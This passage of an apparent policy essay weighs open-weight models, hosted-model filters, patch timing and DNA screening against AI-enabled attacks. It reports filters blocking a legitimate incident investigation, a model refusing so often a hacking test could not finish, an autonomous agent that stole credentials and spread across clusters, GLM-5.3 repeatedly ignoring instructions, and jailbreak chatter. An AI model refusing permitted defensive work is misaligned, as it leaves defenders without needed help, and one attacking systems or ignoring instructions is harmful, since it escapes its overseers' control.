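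Filters also block legitimate work, as Hugging Face found while investigating an attack on its own systems in July 2026. An autonomous AI agent had got in through a malicious dataset, stolen credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company tried to use commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The models' filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

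Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. The company finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left its systems. It says this isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises other organisations to prepare for attacks by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. Four days later, Boudier (2026) published a practical guide to doing so, *Be Ready Before the Attack*.

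Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues more broadly for open models, saying that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that this was overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. Papadatos argued that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

Hugging Face's experience proves less than Delangue suggests. GLM-5.2 helped the company understand an attack it had already detected. Hugging Face also has engineers and hardware that most hospitals lack, and its business depends on open models. Papadatos's comparison is plausible, but it isn't a measurement either. Papadatos also says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", but that advice applies to future releases and doesn't help a hospital whose attackers already have GLM-5.2.

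In SaferAI's own tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. An investigator and an attacker would both find GLM-5.2 easier to work with, so both sides of the argument can cite it.

Providers could reduce the damage by exempting approved security teams from some filters. They would have to approve the teams before an attack, because a company that is being hacked has no time for an identity check. Small organisations would benefit most, since they are the least able to run a 744-billion-weight model themselves.

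### What a safer successor can do

In December 2025 Microsoft released a smaller VibeVoice model with a fixed set of voices to limit deepfakes, and users who need a custom voice must contact the team (Microsoft, 2025). The design is sensible for new users, but a forger can keep using the withdrawn model.

Users have to choose to switch to a new model, even if the old one endangers them. Better general performance gives them a reason to switch, and a provider may stop offering the old version once customers lose interest in it.

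The next version can also be more dangerous. GLM-5.3 solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.2. In separate tests, the security company Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne. A licensor that presents a new release as the safer choice should publish results from the same dangerous-ability tests for both versions.

### How much time defenders need

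Attackers can learn about a new model quickly. Nine days after GLM-5.2 came out, Axios reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to jailbreak for hacking.

Z.ai offered defenders direct help when it announced GLM-5.3 that August. It opened a website for disclosing security flaws and, according to Axios, let maintainers of open-source software ask it to scan their code. By Z.ai's own count, its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. But a flaw remains dangerous until the maintainer fixes it and users install the fix.

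The value of a head start depends on how fast users install fixes. If half of the organisations still exposed install a fix every τ days, the share exposed after t days is

2^(−t/τ)

The table uses invented values of τ and assumes a fix is available on the first day. It compares Z.ai's two-week delay with the roughly four months between Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos and the arrival of GLM-5.3.

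| Time for half to install the fix | Still exposed after 14 days | Still exposed after 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 72% | 6% |
| 180 days | 95% | 63% |

Two weeks barely helps either group. Four months protects most of the faster organisations but leaves the slower ones largely exposed, which supports Papadatos's point about hospitals. People who can install updates and restore systems may help them more than an earlier warning would. Fasano and colleagues describe Anthropic's early partners for Mythos as trusted defenders working on critical software. These partners were a good choice because one maintainer's fix can protect thousands of organisations.

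### Checks that don't depend on the model

A software fix protects against everyone who would have used the flaw, whether they found it with GLM-5.2, a closed model or no AI at all. Screening DNA orders has the same advantage, because a company that makes DNA can check each order for dangerous sequences before shipping it, without knowing how the customer designed the sequence.

Tse and colleagues cite mandatory screening of orders by DNA suppliers as one way to make a society more resilient. Screening has to be mandatory because some suppliers won't do it voluntarily. A law may take years to pass, but willing companies can start sooner. The main drawback for legitimate laboratories is a delay while a supplier reviews an unusual order.

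Such checks matter most in biology, where other defences are slow to build. Unlike a takedown, they remain useful when the next model appears. They don't cover every route to harm, so they work best alongside limits on the model itself.

### When an equal model is weeks away

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI published the assessment on 8 July, and Moonshot released the weights of the stronger Kimi K3 on 27 July. Even if Z.ai had withdrawn GLM-5.2 on 8 July and every copy had vanished, attackers who wanted to run a model themselves would have had to wait only 19 days for a better one.

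That is a strong argument against spending much effort on removing one model, but a poor one if every licensor relies on it. Moonshot could say that K3 scored only 8 points higher on ExploitBench than a model already available, yet the best open-weight score more than doubled in the roughly ten weeks between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

Licensors could avoid this problem by comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date, such as the start of the year. They would then count the whole increase since that date, even if another company caused most of it.

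Removal also works better when licensors act together. If five companies offer equally dangerous models, access stays easy until all five are withdrawn. The companies would need to agree on how dangerous a model must be before they withdraw it, and have some way to check that everyone complies, which will be difficult while American and Chinese licensors are competing. A licensor acting alone would probably do more good by helping software maintainers and supporting outside checks, because these also protect against its rivals' models.

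### Measuring what each response prevents

Hugging Face could measure the effect of removal with data it already has. The next time it removes a popular model, it could publish the original's weekly downloads for the three months before removal and those of all known copies for the three months after. If downloads fell from 10,000 a week to 1,500 across the copies, the removal would have cut visible downloads by 85%. The figure would exclude torrents and private copies, so it would be a better measure of the effect on casual users than on professional attackers.

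Tests of provider refusals need to measure how many attack requests are blocked and how many legitimate ones are blocked by mistake. Authorised testers could send the main providers 100 requests from simulated attacks and 100 from real investigations, with credentials removed, before and after a new filter is introduced. A filter that blocked 80 of the attack requests and 5 of the investigators' would be a clear success. If it blocked 60 of the investigators' requests instead, it would do a lot of harm to defenders, while attackers could still move elsewhere.

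Z.ai's scanning programme could help test how much scanning helps defenders. If more maintainers apply than Z.ai can serve at once, it could choose the order at random. Researchers could then compare how many serious flaws the early and late groups had fixed after 90 days. To test their screening, DNA suppliers could agree to let authorised testers place orders that should trigger a review, and publish the share that did.

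The hardest thing to measure is where attackers run their models and what they do when a provider blocks them. For each attack involving AI, police and security companies could record whether the attacker used a hosted service, rented chips or private hardware. Many entries would be blank at first. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it had a log of more than 17,000 actions but still couldn't tell which model was behind it.
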